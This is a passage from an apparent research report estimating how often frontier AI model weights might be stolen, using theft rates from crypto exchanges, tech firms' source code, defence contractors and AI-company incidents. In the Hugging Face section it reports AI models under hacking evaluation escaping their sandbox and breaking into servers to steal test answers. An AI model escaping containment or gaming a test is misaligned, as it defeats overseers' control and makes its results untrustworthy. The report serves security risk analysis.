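**Uneven security.** Differences in security between exchanges and AI developers could bias the estimate in either direction. Thieves have targeted exchanges for over a decade, and exchanges may have learned more from this than AI developers have from attacks on them, in which case the exchange theft rate is too low to apply to AI developers. If AI developers are better protected, it is too high. Restricting the class to the largest exchanges removes the worst-run firms but doesn't establish whether the remaining ones are better protected than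 AI developers. The Bybit thieves got in through a supplier, which suggests that a firm's own defences are not enough to protect it, and AI developers have suppliers too.

A defensible range from this class is about 0.5% to 8% per developer per year. The top is the uncorrected recent rate for the 20 largest exchanges. It is reasonable if AI developers now face attackers as persistent as those who rob exchanges, and if an intruder with comparable access can usually take the weights. The bottom is one third of the long-run rate of 1.5%, where one third is a guess at the share of intruders who stole keys that could also have copied a file of several terabytes. For ten developers over three years, assuming independence, the range implies a 14% to 92% chance of at least one theft.

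## Evidence from thefts of source code at technology companies

Source code is the text that programmers write to create software. The technology companies that own the most valuable code have staff and networks similar to those of AI developers, and a few, such as Google and Microsoft, train AI models themselves.

The drawback of this record is that code thefts do not appear on any public ledger, so we mostly know about those that the perpetrators boasted about or that the victims chose, or were legally required, to report.

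### The Lapsus$ campaign

Lapsus$ was an extortion gang that attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that studied major incidents, found that several gangs with overlapping members used the same methods, so it didn't try to determine which gang carried out each attack.

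Three of the victims, Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft, were among the world's most valuable technology companies, and all three lost data within a month of each other.

The chip designer Nvidia discovered an intrusion on 23 February 2022. A spokesperson confirmed that the thief had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. SecurityWeek reported that the passwords of more than 71,000 employees had probably leaked. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of Nvidia's data and released about 150 gigabytes. The stolen data included two code-signing certificates, which software makers use to prove that a program is theirs. Criminals later used the certificates to disguise malware.

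Samsung confirmed in March that intruders had taken "some source code relating to the operation of Galaxy devices". Engadget's *Samsung confirms hackers compromised its systems and stole Galaxy source code* reports that the intruders shared a 190-gigabyte file. The file reportedly included the code that starts up every recent Galaxy model. In a statement quoted by MSSP Alert, Samsung said it expected no impact on its business or customers.

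Microsoft lost about 37 gigabytes of code from more than 250 projects. In its report on the gang, Microsoft says the intruders had taken over a single account with limited access. They announced the theft before they had finished, which helped the security team cut them off. Microsoft adds that it doesn't rely on keeping its code secret.

The gang mostly got in by using other people's credentials. Its members bought stolen passwords on criminal forums, paid employees for access, and talked help desks into resetting accounts. The Board found no use of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

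Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members as of April 2022. It offered up to $20,000 a week for inside access to phone companies. Some of the gangs in the Board's review paid for stolen logins with cryptocurrency they had taken from earlier victims. Fortune (2022) reported that researchers working for the victims had traced the attacks to a 16-year-old living at his mother's house near Oxford.

Police arrested two teenage members of Lapsus$ in January 2022, a month before they took part in the Nvidia theft, according to SC Media's *Teen Lapsus$ hackers found guilty of high-profile cyberattacks*. One of them later broke into Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, while on bail in a hotel. Police had confiscated his laptop, so he used an Amazon Fire Stick, the hotel television and a mobile phone, according to BBC's *Lapsus$: GTA 6 hacker handed indefinite hospital order*. He posted clips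 and source code from an unreleased game, and Rockstar told the court that recovering from the hack had cost it $5 million. The two were 18 and 17 when judges sentenced them in December 2023, according to the City of London Police (2023).

On RAND's scale, the gang's size and the length of its campaign fit OC3, while its tools and budget look closer to OC2. Either way, it was far weaker than an intelligence service. Its victims had the money and staff expertise to build almost any defence, but they still lost code and credentials that mattered to their main products. A rich AI developer with a good security team therefore can't assume that only states can steal from it.

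Some of the gang's attacks failed, however, and the Board found that organizations with mature, layered defences held up best. The Board does not give the number of failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from its report. It also describes some of the thefts as "smash-and-grab" raids, in which the thieves took what they could reach quickly and missed more valuable data. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they could have reached the data each company guarded most closely.

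### Thefts by states

Google announced in January 2010 that attackers operating from China had broken into its network the month before and stolen intellectual property. The New York Times later reported that the attackers had taken code for the system that checks users' passwords. Google said the same campaign had targeted at least 20 other large companies, but only a handful identified themselves.

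Microsoft has twice reported that Russian state hackers got into its code. In 2020 the attackers hid malware in updates from SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and used it to break into the networks of many SolarWinds customers. At Microsoft they downloaded code for Intune, Exchange and the cloud service Azure, including details of how Azure verifies its customers, according to The Stack. Microsoft said they took a "small subset" of each product's components, according to Redmondmag's *Solorigate Attackers Saw Microsoft Code* (2021). The attackers were looking for passwords and similar secrets, but Microsoft said the code contained none.

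The same group came back three years later. Microsoft detected it in the company's email system on 12 January 2024. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from stolen emails to get into some source code repositories. The group also made up to ten times as many attempts of some kinds, such as guessing passwords, in February as in January. SecurityWeek reported that the group "stole source code", but Microsoft's statement mentions only access.

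F5 sells equipment that directs and protects traffic to large websites. On 9 August 2025 it detected an intruder that had been in its systems for a long time, and it disclosed the breach 67 days later (SiliconANGLE, *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files*, 2025). The intruder had taken part of the source code for BIG-IP, F5's main product line, and information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public. The US cybersecurity agency warned that the code could give the attackers a technical advantage (quoted in FedRAMP, *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01*, 2025). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says investigators have since attributed the theft to an espionage group based in China, and that independent reviews found no sign of tampering with F5's code.

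The state attackers seem to have wanted code mainly to find things such as passwords or flaws that would let them into customers' networks. Lapsus$ wanted attention, and ran a public channel with tens of thousands of followers where it held polls on whom to attack next, so its thefts must be much more likely to become public than thefts by states. But even criminal cases often stay hidden. The Board complains of "chronic underreporting" by companies, and some known victims of Lapsus$ refused to take part in the Board's review.

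### A rate for large technology companies

One reasonable list is the 20 most valuable technology companies in the world at the start of 2021, which gives 100 firm-years from 2021 through 2025. Outsiders are known to have reached source code at these firms five times, a rate of 5% per firm-year. Three of the cases were at Microsoft, disclosed in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and the other two were at Nvidia and Samsung in 2022.

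The table compares this list with a shorter and a longer one, and with stricter definitions of theft. It uses the date each case was disclosed. The table includes Nvidia on the assumption that the stolen proprietary information contained code, although the company's statement didn't mention any. The last column counts only companies that lost code for a central product. It includes Nvidia, Samsung and F5, but not Microsoft, because Microsoft lost only small parts of very large products.

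| Firms, 2021–2025 | Firm-years | Outsiders reached code | Outsiders took code | Outsiders took code for a central product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 most valuable technology companies | 25 | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 0 (0%) |
| 20 most valuable technology companies | 100 | 5 (5%) | 4 (4%) | 2 (2%) |
| About 75 technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies | 375 | 5 (1.3%) | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.5%) |

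The result ranges from zero to 12%, depending on the list and the definition. Microsoft makes up a fifth of the shortest list and was the victim of every theft counted in it. The longest list drops Samsung because it isn't American and adds F5, which is far too small for the other two lists.

The definition of a central product matters just as much. Counting the code for verifying Azure's customers as central would add Microsoft's 2021 case and change the top row from 0% to 4%. None of these cases would count if the definition required a complete, working copy of a firm's main product, the closest equivalent to a full set of weights. Finding no such theft in 100 firm-years is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

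All the counts are minimums. Smaller incidents get little press, and including subsidiaries would add at least one more theft, from Amazon's video service Twitch in 2021.

The five cases are also weaker evidence than they appear to be, because one gang carried out three of them in a single month and one Russian group carried out the other two, both at Microsoft. A 95% confidence interval for the middle row's 5% would run from about 1.6% to 12% if the cases were independent, but they are closer to two campaigns than to five separate thefts. Microsoft had three of the cases in five firm-years, while the other 19 firms had two in 95 firm-years, or about 2%.

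An AI developer could reasonably ask whether it is more like Microsoft or the other 19 companies. Microsoft is an unusually attractive target because so many governments and companies run its software. A frontier developer has far fewer systems for an intruder to get into, but foreign intelligence services may be just as interested in it.

The chosen years probably push the rate up, since they include the Lapsus$ campaign. Starting in 2010 and adding Google's case gives six cases in 320 firm-years, or about 1.9%. However, more thefts probably went unreported in the earlier years, because US regulators did not require listed companies to report serious incidents promptly until December 2023.

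### Code compared with weights

On the six criteria, this class matches AI developers best on the defenders.

| Criterion | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker skill | Good | The cases include both a weak criminal gang and OC4 state groups |
| Attacker motive | Fair | States want code mainly for finding flaws, and criminals want ransom or fame |
| Defender's security | Good | The victims are large technology companies, some of which train AI models |
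| Size and portability | Fair | Thieves took tens or hundreds of gigabytes, but even part of the code is useful |
| Visibility of successes | Mixed | Lapsus$ publicised its thefts, while states hide theirs |
| Countable denominator | Good | Anyone can list large technology companies, including those with no known theft |

The most important difference between source code and model weights is where they are kept. A software company's programmers need its code to do their jobs, so many of them keep copies on their own machines, and an intruder who takes over one ordinary account may find a lot of it. Microsoft's 2022 loss came from a single account. Weights can stay on a few servers, and most employees never need a copy. A developer that keeps them there should lose them less often than software companies lose code.

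How much less often weights would be stolen than source code depends on how people at the company work. Researchers need the weights every day to train a model further, test it or study its internals. They can do this on the company's servers without downloading anything, but their accounts must still be able to load the weights. An intruder who controls one of those accounts can load them too. Tight restrictions also slow research, so competing developers have a reason to loosen them. If hundreds of researchers can read the weights, the difference from source code is much smaller than the server setup alone would suggest.

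Weights are larger than most stolen code, but the difference in size is far smaller than that between weights and cryptocurrency keys. Dean's figure of two terabytes is about ten times what Lapsus$ published from Samsung and twice what it claimed to have taken from Nvidia. The Board also lists a theft of 750 gigabytes from the games company Electronic Arts. Any alarms these companies had didn't stop attackers from taking hundreds of gigabytes. Some of the larger figures in the Board's list are less reliable because the list includes attackers' own claims. In one entry, a telecommunications company is listed as losing more than 10 petabytes, which would take about three months to download at 10 gigabits per second.

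Partial thefts are a bigger problem for the comparison than size. A thief who gets a tenth of a company's code can still search it for flaws or publish it to embarrass the owner, but a model won't run on a tenth of its weights. Microsoft interrupted the gang in 2022 and still lost 37 gigabytes, whereas an AI developer that interrupted a thief at the same stage might lose nothing usable. Most cases in the table involved only part of the victim's code, so the rate is too high as an estimate for weight theft.

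Companies may also guard code less carefully than AI developers guard weights. Microsoft can say it doesn't depend on secrecy because a competitor couldn't do much with fragments of Windows or Azure, and millions of customers would stay with Microsoft. No developer of a closed model could say the same about its weights. This difference makes defenders more careful, but it also makes attackers more determined. A state that will spend months inside F5's systems to learn about flaws in network equipment would presumably spend at least as long trying to steal a frontier model.

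We can build a range for weight theft from the list of 20 firms by treating criminals and states separately. Lapsus$ stole from these firms at a rate of 3% per firm-year, which needs little correction for unreported thefts because the gang announced its thefts. The rate for the Russian group was 2%. If one in three such state intrusions becomes public, the true rate for states is 6%, and the total is 9%. Intruders who spend months moving from one account to another might reach the weights and copy them in full half the time, which gives about 4.5%.

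For the low end, we start from the 2% for central products and don't correct for hidden thefts. If one engineer in ten can read the weights, an intruder who takes over a random engineer's account has a one-in-ten chance of reaching them, which gives 0.2%. The one-in-three, one-half and one-in-ten figures are all guesses, and changing any of them would change the range in proportion.

The source code record therefore supports a chance of theft of roughly 0.2% to 5% per developer per year. The range for large exchanges was 0.5% to 8%, so the two ranges mostly overlap. Assuming independence, the source code range implies a 6% to 79% chance of at least one theft among ten developers over three years.

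## Evidence from thefts of weapon designs at defence contractors

Thefts of weapon designs are the best record of how governments steal a rival's strategic technology for their own use, which is the kind of attack security planners fear most. A government that steals the plans of a fighter jet wants to build something similar or learn how to shoot the jet down. By contrast, North Korea robs cryptocurrency exchanges for money, and the states that took source code mostly wanted a way into other people's networks. A government stealing weapon designs needs no buyer and can spend years on one target, and the same would be true of a government that wanted a frontier model. States once stole weapon designs mainly through human spies, most famously inside the Manhattan Project, but the break-ins to contractors' computers since about 2007 are closer to what an AI developer would face.

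In most of the known cases, the victims are American defence contractors, which design and build weapons for the armed forces, and US officials link the hackers to China. The Chinese government denies the accusations.

### The F-35 and the C-17

The F-35 stealth fighter is the most expensive weapons programme in history. In 2009 Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported that intruders had broken into the project repeatedly since at least 2007 and copied several terabytes of data about its design and electronics. They got in through the networks of two or three contractors. They encrypted the data as they took it, so investigators could not tell exactly what was stolen. The intruders did not reach the most sensitive material, which the project kept on computers with no internet connection.

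According to an account in The Conversation, the lead contractor, Lockheed Martin, sent its lawyers to meet the hacker whom the Air Force had brought in to investigate the break-ins. Investigators eventually found that intruders had breached Lockheed's network "repeatedly", but could not determine how many times.

A US National Security Agency slide leaked by Edward Snowden indicates the scale of the wider campaign. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the agency believed that China had taken 50 terabytes from US defence and government networks, including details of the F-35's radar and engine, and had made more than 500 significant intrusions into Defense Department systems. The Washington Times (2015) reports that the F-35 programme office replied that the leaked documents showed only unclassified data about the jet.

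Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, admitted conspiring with two people in China from October 2008 to March 2014 to break into American contractors' networks, including Boeing's. A court sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) identifies the other two as Chinese military officers. The officers did the hacking, while Su told them which companies to target and which files to take. From one 1,467-page list of files, he picked out 146 files and folders.

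The group's largest known theft was of files on the C-17, a military transport plane. Its members wrote that they had got into Boeing's network in January 2010 and taken 65 gigabytes, in 630,000 files and 85,000 folders, according to Softpedia's *Two co-conspirators doing the hacking have not been identified*. These figures come from the thieves, who may have wanted to impress whoever was paying them. The sentencing document gives 85,000 files, probably by confusing files with folders. The group also stole F-22 and F-35 documents, including a flight test plan that had taken skilled staff nearly 60,000 hours to produce. According to Jim Sciutto's book *Shadow War*, as quoted by OODA Loop, the group was inside Boeing's network for three years before anyone noticed.

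### The 2013 list and the 2018 theft

In January 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* that the Defense Department and its contractors had suffered "staggering losses of system design information". The public version did not name the systems, but The Washington Post obtained a confidential version that listed more than two dozen, including the Patriot, THAAD and Aegis missile defences, the Black Hawk helicopter and the F-35. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the Post's report as *U.S. weapons systems compromised* (2013).

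The list does not show how much of each design was compromised. Martinez, Meek and colleagues (2013) describe the designs as "at least partially compromised" in *Major U.S. Weapons Compromised By Chinese Hackers, Report Warns*, and an official told them the extent was unclear. The Board did not accuse China, although other officials did. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the intrusions had eroded the American advantage.

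In January and February 2018, hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Concord Monitor, the data included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile and the submarine force's electronic warfare library. Investigators blamed a regional branch of China's Ministry of State Security. The contractor, which officials did not name, had stored the data on an unclassified network, although officials thought the material would count as classified when combined.

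The Navy then ordered a review. *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) concluded that rivals had stolen "massive amounts" of national security information, and it described a "flood of breaches", according to Federal News Network.

The public first learned of these American cases through leaks, anonymous officials or a prosecution, rather than from the victims. A count based only on contractors' announcements would have missed almost all of them.

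### How much the military was told

The best measure of under-reporting comes from contractors to US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM), which relies on private airlines, shipping companies and technology firms to move American troops and equipment around the world. In 2013 the Senate Armed Services Committee began investigating how many computer break-ins these companies had suffered and how many TRANSCOM knew about. It published the results in 2014 as *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*.

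The committee found about 50 successful intrusions or other "cyber events" between 1 June 2012 and 30 May 2013. At least 20 were successful intrusions by an "advanced persistent threat", a term for sophisticated attackers who often work for governments. Investigators attributed all 20 to China. TRANSCOM knew of two. (The report's introduction gives one, but its summary and conclusions give two.)

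The total of 20 combines two searches, as the committee explains in *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*.

| Where the committee looked | Successful intrusions linked to China | Known to TRANSCOM |
|---|---|---|
| A survey of 11 contractors | 11 | 1 |
| Records of the FBI and Defense Department agencies on 79 contractors | at least 9 | 1 |
| Total | at least 20 | 2 |

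The survey mostly covered the first half of 2013, and one of its 20 intrusions dates from that August, so not all of them fall within the stated year. This hardly affects the main result that the organization with the most direct interest in the intrusions had heard of one in ten.

The public presumably knew of even fewer, and the committee did not name the victims when it published. Yet the FBI or some part of the Defense Department knew of nearly all of the 20. A theft can therefore be known to government agencies and still be missing from any count an outside forecaster could make.

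Requiring contractors to report intrusions did little to help. More than 80 companies had contracts that required them to tell TRANSCOM about certain intrusions, but the command received only two such reports from October 2010 to August 2013. None of the contractors who discussed the clause with the committee interpreted it as the command had intended.

It would be a mistake to apply the one-in-ten figure directly to stolen weights. It could be too low, because some of the break-ins the committee counted at transport and technology firms may have done little harm, and a company that lost its most valuable asset would find it harder to keep quiet. But the 20 intrusions include only those that somebody detected, which could make the figure too high. Eight of the 11 surveyed firms knew of no intrusions, and the committee pointed out that this did not mean they had had none.

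The inquiry also provides a rate with a known denominator, which is rare in this field. The FBI had warned 16 of the 79 contractors about 20 events, with four companies receiving two warnings each. Nine of the events were successful intrusions linked to China, so they hit between five and nine companies, or 6% to 11% of the 79 in one year. The rate of serious thefts must be lower than this rate of break-ins.

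### Matching the record to AI developers

This class does better than cryptocurrency or source code on the attackers and worse on the counting.

| Criterion | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker skill | Very good | Military and intelligence officers ran long campaigns, which fits OC4 |
| Attacker motive | Very good | The thieves' governments wanted to use or counter the technology |
| Defender's security | Fair | Large contractors are experienced, but thieves often got in through weaker partners or unclassified networks |
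| Size and portability | Good | Known hauls run from 65 gigabytes to several terabytes |
| Visibility of successes | Poor | Cases surface years late, usually through leaks |
| Countable denominator | Poor | Over 10,000 US contractors have security clearance, and few of them hold a major design |

An AI developer could object that these thefts overstate its own risk, because many companies hold parts of a weapon design and a thief needs to find only one that is careless. Companies in several countries helped to build the F-35, and Fortune (2017) describes a later theft of F-35 data in Australia. Usually only the developer and perhaps a cloud provider hold a model's weights, so there are fewer places to attack. Many of the thefts also happened when defences were poor. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2013 that the Pentagon's own testers were very successful at defeating its systems with tools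 anyone could download.

Weapon designs stay valuable for decades, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within a year or so. The developer might add that this gives thieves of weapon designs far longer to succeed. This is a weaker point, because an annual rate already allows for long exposure, although a patient thief can still use the extra time to wait for a mistake.

The opposite objection is that known cases understate the risk because most thefts stay secret. This deserves more weight than the objection about careless partners, because the Senate inquiry measured under-reporting, though only for one group of contractors. The objection about careless partners depends on how much safer a single developer is than a long chain of suppliers, which nobody has measured.

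The biggest mismatch is the same as for source code, and neither objection addresses it. Part of a stolen weapon design is useful, whereas part of a model mostly isn't. Su could reduce nearly 1,500 pages of file names to 146 items because single documents were worth having. A rival's engineers can learn from a flight test plan even if they never see a drawing of the wing.

The F-35 thefts show that states can remove several terabytes, so the size of a model's weights alone won't stop them. The need for a complete copy might, since none of these thieves is known to have obtained a whole design. Long access would partly offset this difficulty, because intruders who spent three years inside a developer's network, as Su's partners reportedly did at Boeing, could return for the missing pieces if the developer kept the same model that long.

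### One firm, one programme or the whole sector

The rate depends heavily on what we count. A reasonable set of large contractors is the ten biggest in the United States from 2007 through 2018, which gives 120 firm-years. Of these, only Boeing and Lockheed Martin are named as victims in the cases above. If the F-35 intruders stole from three large contractors, not just Lockheed, the number of victims rises to four. We exclude the company robbed in 2018 because nobody has said which it was.

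The table's estimate for programmes uses the 2013 list, which has about 25 compromised designs. It also relies on guesses that the Pentagon had 100 major programmes and that the thefts took place over six years.

| Unit | Cases | Exposure | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large contractor, known theft of design data | 2 to 4 | 120 firm-years | 1.7% to 3.3% |
| One major weapons programme, design at least partly compromised | about 25 | 600 programme-years | 4% |
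| One transport contractor, successful intrusion linked to China | 5 to 9 | 79 firm-years | 6% to 11% |

Each year, the chance that a foreign state steals something sensitive from at least one defence contractor is close to 100%. The claim that China steals American weapon designs all the time is about the whole sector, so it is compatible with a low rate for any one firm.

The contractor rate is the easiest to convert to a rate for AI developers, although its numerator is uncertain. Prosecutors in the Su case admitted that they did not know which company some of the files had been stolen from. The period also starts with a known theft, which pushes the rate up.

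The low estimate starts from the two identified victims, or 1.7% a year. If one such theft in three becomes public, as for state thefts of source code, the true rate is 5%. If one thief in ten would get a complete copy of something as closely guarded as weights, the estimate is 0.5%. The high estimate starts from four victims, or 3.3% a year. Replacing one in three with the Senate's figure of one in ten raises this to 33%, and if three thieves in ten would get a complete copy, the estimate is 10%. The shares of complete copies are guesses, and they affect the estimates as much as the correction for secrecy does.

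The defence record therefore supports an annual theft probability of about 0.5% to 10% for a single frontier developer. The upper end is higher than for exchanges or source code, mainly because so many thefts of weapon designs stay hidden. Assuming independence, this range implies a 14% to 96% chance of at least one theft among ten developers over three years.

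## Leaks and break-ins at AI developers themselves

Theft rates for keys, code and weapon designs all need corrections before they apply to model weights, and most of those corrections are guesses. Incidents at AI developers need far less correction because the victims are the companies whose risk is being estimated, or similar ones, and in a few cases the files taken or leaked were weights. But the incidents are few, and the worst of them happened either to a small company or to developers that had already given copies to outsiders.

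The table covers the main incidents that had become public by 5 December 2026. A "leak by an authorised recipient" means the copy came from outsiders the developer had given the weights to. "Unauthorised access" means outsiders used a model without getting a copy of it. A "test" is a break-in by security researchers who report what they find.

| When | Organization | What got out, or what the intruder reached | Class |
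|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to spring 2023 | Google | Files on AI chips and data centres, copied by an employee | Theft of other secrets |
| October 2022 | NovelAI, a small maker of story and image generators | Weights of its image model, and source code | Weight theft |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Staff discussions of research on an internal forum | Theft of other secrets |
| March 2023 | Meta | Weights of the LLaMA language models | Leak by an authorised recipient |
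| January 2024 | Mistral, a French developer | Compressed weights of an older model | Leak by an authorised recipient |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Details of an unreleased model, left in a public database | Other secrets, exposed by accident |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | Unauthorised access |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Credentials for code repositories | Theft of other secrets |
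| July 2026 | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Credentials and internal data | Theft of other secrets |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Staff accounts and internal code | Test |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies | Customers' secrets, datasets and "incomplete models" | Theft of other secrets, possibly weight theft |
| Reported November 2026 | Three AI hosting companies | The text customers sent to models | Theft of other secrets |

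### Three cases of lost weights

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and let researchers at universities, companies and public bodies apply for a copy of the weights. It approved applications case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each comes to about 130 gigabytes, a few hours' download on a decent home connection.

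Meta sent takedown notices, which removed some copies, but many others remained online. Within about ten days, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but nobody seems to have publicly identified the leaker. It could have been an approved researcher, a colleague of one, or someone who had applied under false pretences. In any of these cases, the copy came from Meta's release programme, not from a break-in at Meta.

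The LLaMA leak is therefore very weak evidence about the chance of theft from a developer that shares its weights with no outsiders. The leak was likely because so many people held a copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of a leak within the year is then more than 99% with 5,000 holders and about 5% with 50. An employee of a closed developer also has more to lose than an outside researcher, and may work with the weights on the company's servers without ever holding a copy. Meta had less reason to be strict than a closed developer, since it was already handing the model out and gave away the next version that July.

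However, some AI developers do share their weights with outsiders. OpenAI's models run in Microsoft's data centres, and Anthropic's run in those of Amazon and Google, so another company's staff maintain some of the machines that hold the weights. These partners are few and have strong commercial reasons to be careful, so this arrangement is much closer to the case with 50 holders than to the one with 5,000.

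Mistral had a similar but smaller leak in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face and people who tried it noticed how much it resembled Mistral's. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. It was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's freely available Llama 2 (a watermark is a hidden feature that lets the owner recognise a copy). Mensch didn't demand its removal but suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. The leak is relevant to developers that install their models on customers' machines, but has little relevance to those that only answer requests from their own servers.

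NovelAI's case is different because outsiders broke in. In October 2022, a few days after the company launched an image generator, they got into its code repositories, and the weights were soon circulating online. NovelAI had kept those weights closed, and the copies worked, so the incident counts as weight theft under the definition used here.

The NovelAI theft is weak evidence about frontier developers, though. NovelAI was a start-up with a tiny fraction of their security budget. Its model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so the thieves knew how to run it. Such a model takes up a few gigabytes, hundreds of times less than the two terabytes that Dean assumes for a frontier model. The case does show that people will steal weights when they can, even when a close substitute is free.

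Bengio and colleagues found that no weight theft had been confirmed as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are easy to reconcile with this finding, since the leaked copies were ones the developers had chosen to share. The NovelAI case is harder, because the company confirmed the break-in. Its notice mentioned proprietary software and source code but not weights, though that seems too technical a reason to set the case aside. The finding makes more sense as a statement about leading developers, and for them it still holds.

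### What intruders reached at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed their latest research. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to the report. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, on the grounds that no customer data was involved and they believed the hacker was a private individual.

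Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year from May 2022 copying more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, in a form that Google's monitoring missed. The files described the chips, data centres and software that Google uses to train and run large models, but included no model weights. Ding was meanwhile setting up an AI company in China, and Google only discovered the copying in late 2023, after he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Documents are much easier to smuggle out than terabytes of weights, so Ding's success does not mean he could have taken a model. But he went unnoticed for well over a year at a company with some of the best security in the industry.

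In April 2026, people gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview but did not copy the model. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and had limited it to about 40 companies. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that a handful of people in a private online forum started using it on the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they proved their access with screenshots and a live demonstration.

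Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one of the users worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was hosted, partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group was still using the model two weeks later. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and that it had no evidence so far that its own systems were affected.

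The group could send requests to the model, but nothing in the reports suggests that it obtained the weights. The word "leaked" in the headline could easily lead someone to count this as weight theft. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum could get in, China must have done so already. That is speculation, and it also concerns access to the model rather than theft of its weights.

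Details of the same model had leaked a few weeks earlier. Anthropic had left them in a publicly accessible database through what it called human error, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap*.

OpenAI had two incidents within three months. In May 2026, attackers tampered with a popular set of free programming tools, infected the devices of some OpenAI developers, and took credentials for code repositories, according to *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Cyberattack* (2026), a blog post by technonovaplus that gives few details. On 25 July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron broke in through OpenAI's public help forum, as they describe in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. They took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one to reach the company's main internal code repository less than 72 hours after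 finding the first flaw.

To prove it, rootxharsh and colleagues submitted a harmless proposed change to the code, then stopped. They had reported the first flaw to OpenAI that morning, and the company fixed its side about 14 hours later. OpenAI later paid them $6,500 but noted that its rules for outside testers excluded the forum. They believe they could also have used the accounts to reach employees' emails and messages, because staff connect many services to ChatGPT. They did not look for model weights and do not mention them.

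To steal the weights, an intruder who can read internal code still has to find the servers that hold them, get an account that can load them, and move a very large file out. Hacktron attempted none of this, and we don't know at which point OpenAI would have noticed. The test does show that three skilled people with commercial AI tools could get past the outer defences of a leading developer in a few days, which looks like OC2 or OC3 work on RAND's scale. It isn't a random sample, because we hear about tests that succeed and rarely about those that fail.

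### Companies that store or run models

Several of the 2026 incidents hit companies that handle other people's models. They matter here because a model's owner can lose it through a supplier, which is how Bybit lost its coins.

The oddest case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability in a sealed environment. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of the site's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Nobody has reported that they took a closed model, but a thief who wanted weights might have found some, since Hugging Face stores private models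 as well as public ones.

The closest recent case to weight theft is the pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Criminals broke in twice in October 2026, and in the first attack they used the company's own credentials to get into customers' accounts. Fireworks said the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of these accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

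"Incomplete" might mean that customers had not finished training the models, or that parts of the files were missing. An unfinished model may still run, and if it does, taking it from a customer who had kept it private would be weight theft. Fireworks hasn't said whose models they were. Many companies use hosts like Fireworks to run models that anyone can download, as the software company Notion did, so the models are unlikely to have included a frontier model.

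Criminals who want to profit from someone else's AI also have an easier option than stealing weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a wave of attacks in which gangs hijack companies' paid access to models and resell it. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a day. The gangs don't need their own hardware or terabytes of storage. As long as this works, ordinary criminals should be less interested in weights, and the main threat is likely to come from states and people who want to publish a model or use it without restrictions.

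### Why a theft might stay unknown

In all three cases of lost weights, the files ended up online for anyone to download. A thief who keeps the files private leaves no such trace. Besides the reasons Banerjee gives, a state has reason to stay silent so that it can return for the next model, because a developer that learns of a theft looks for the way in and closes it.

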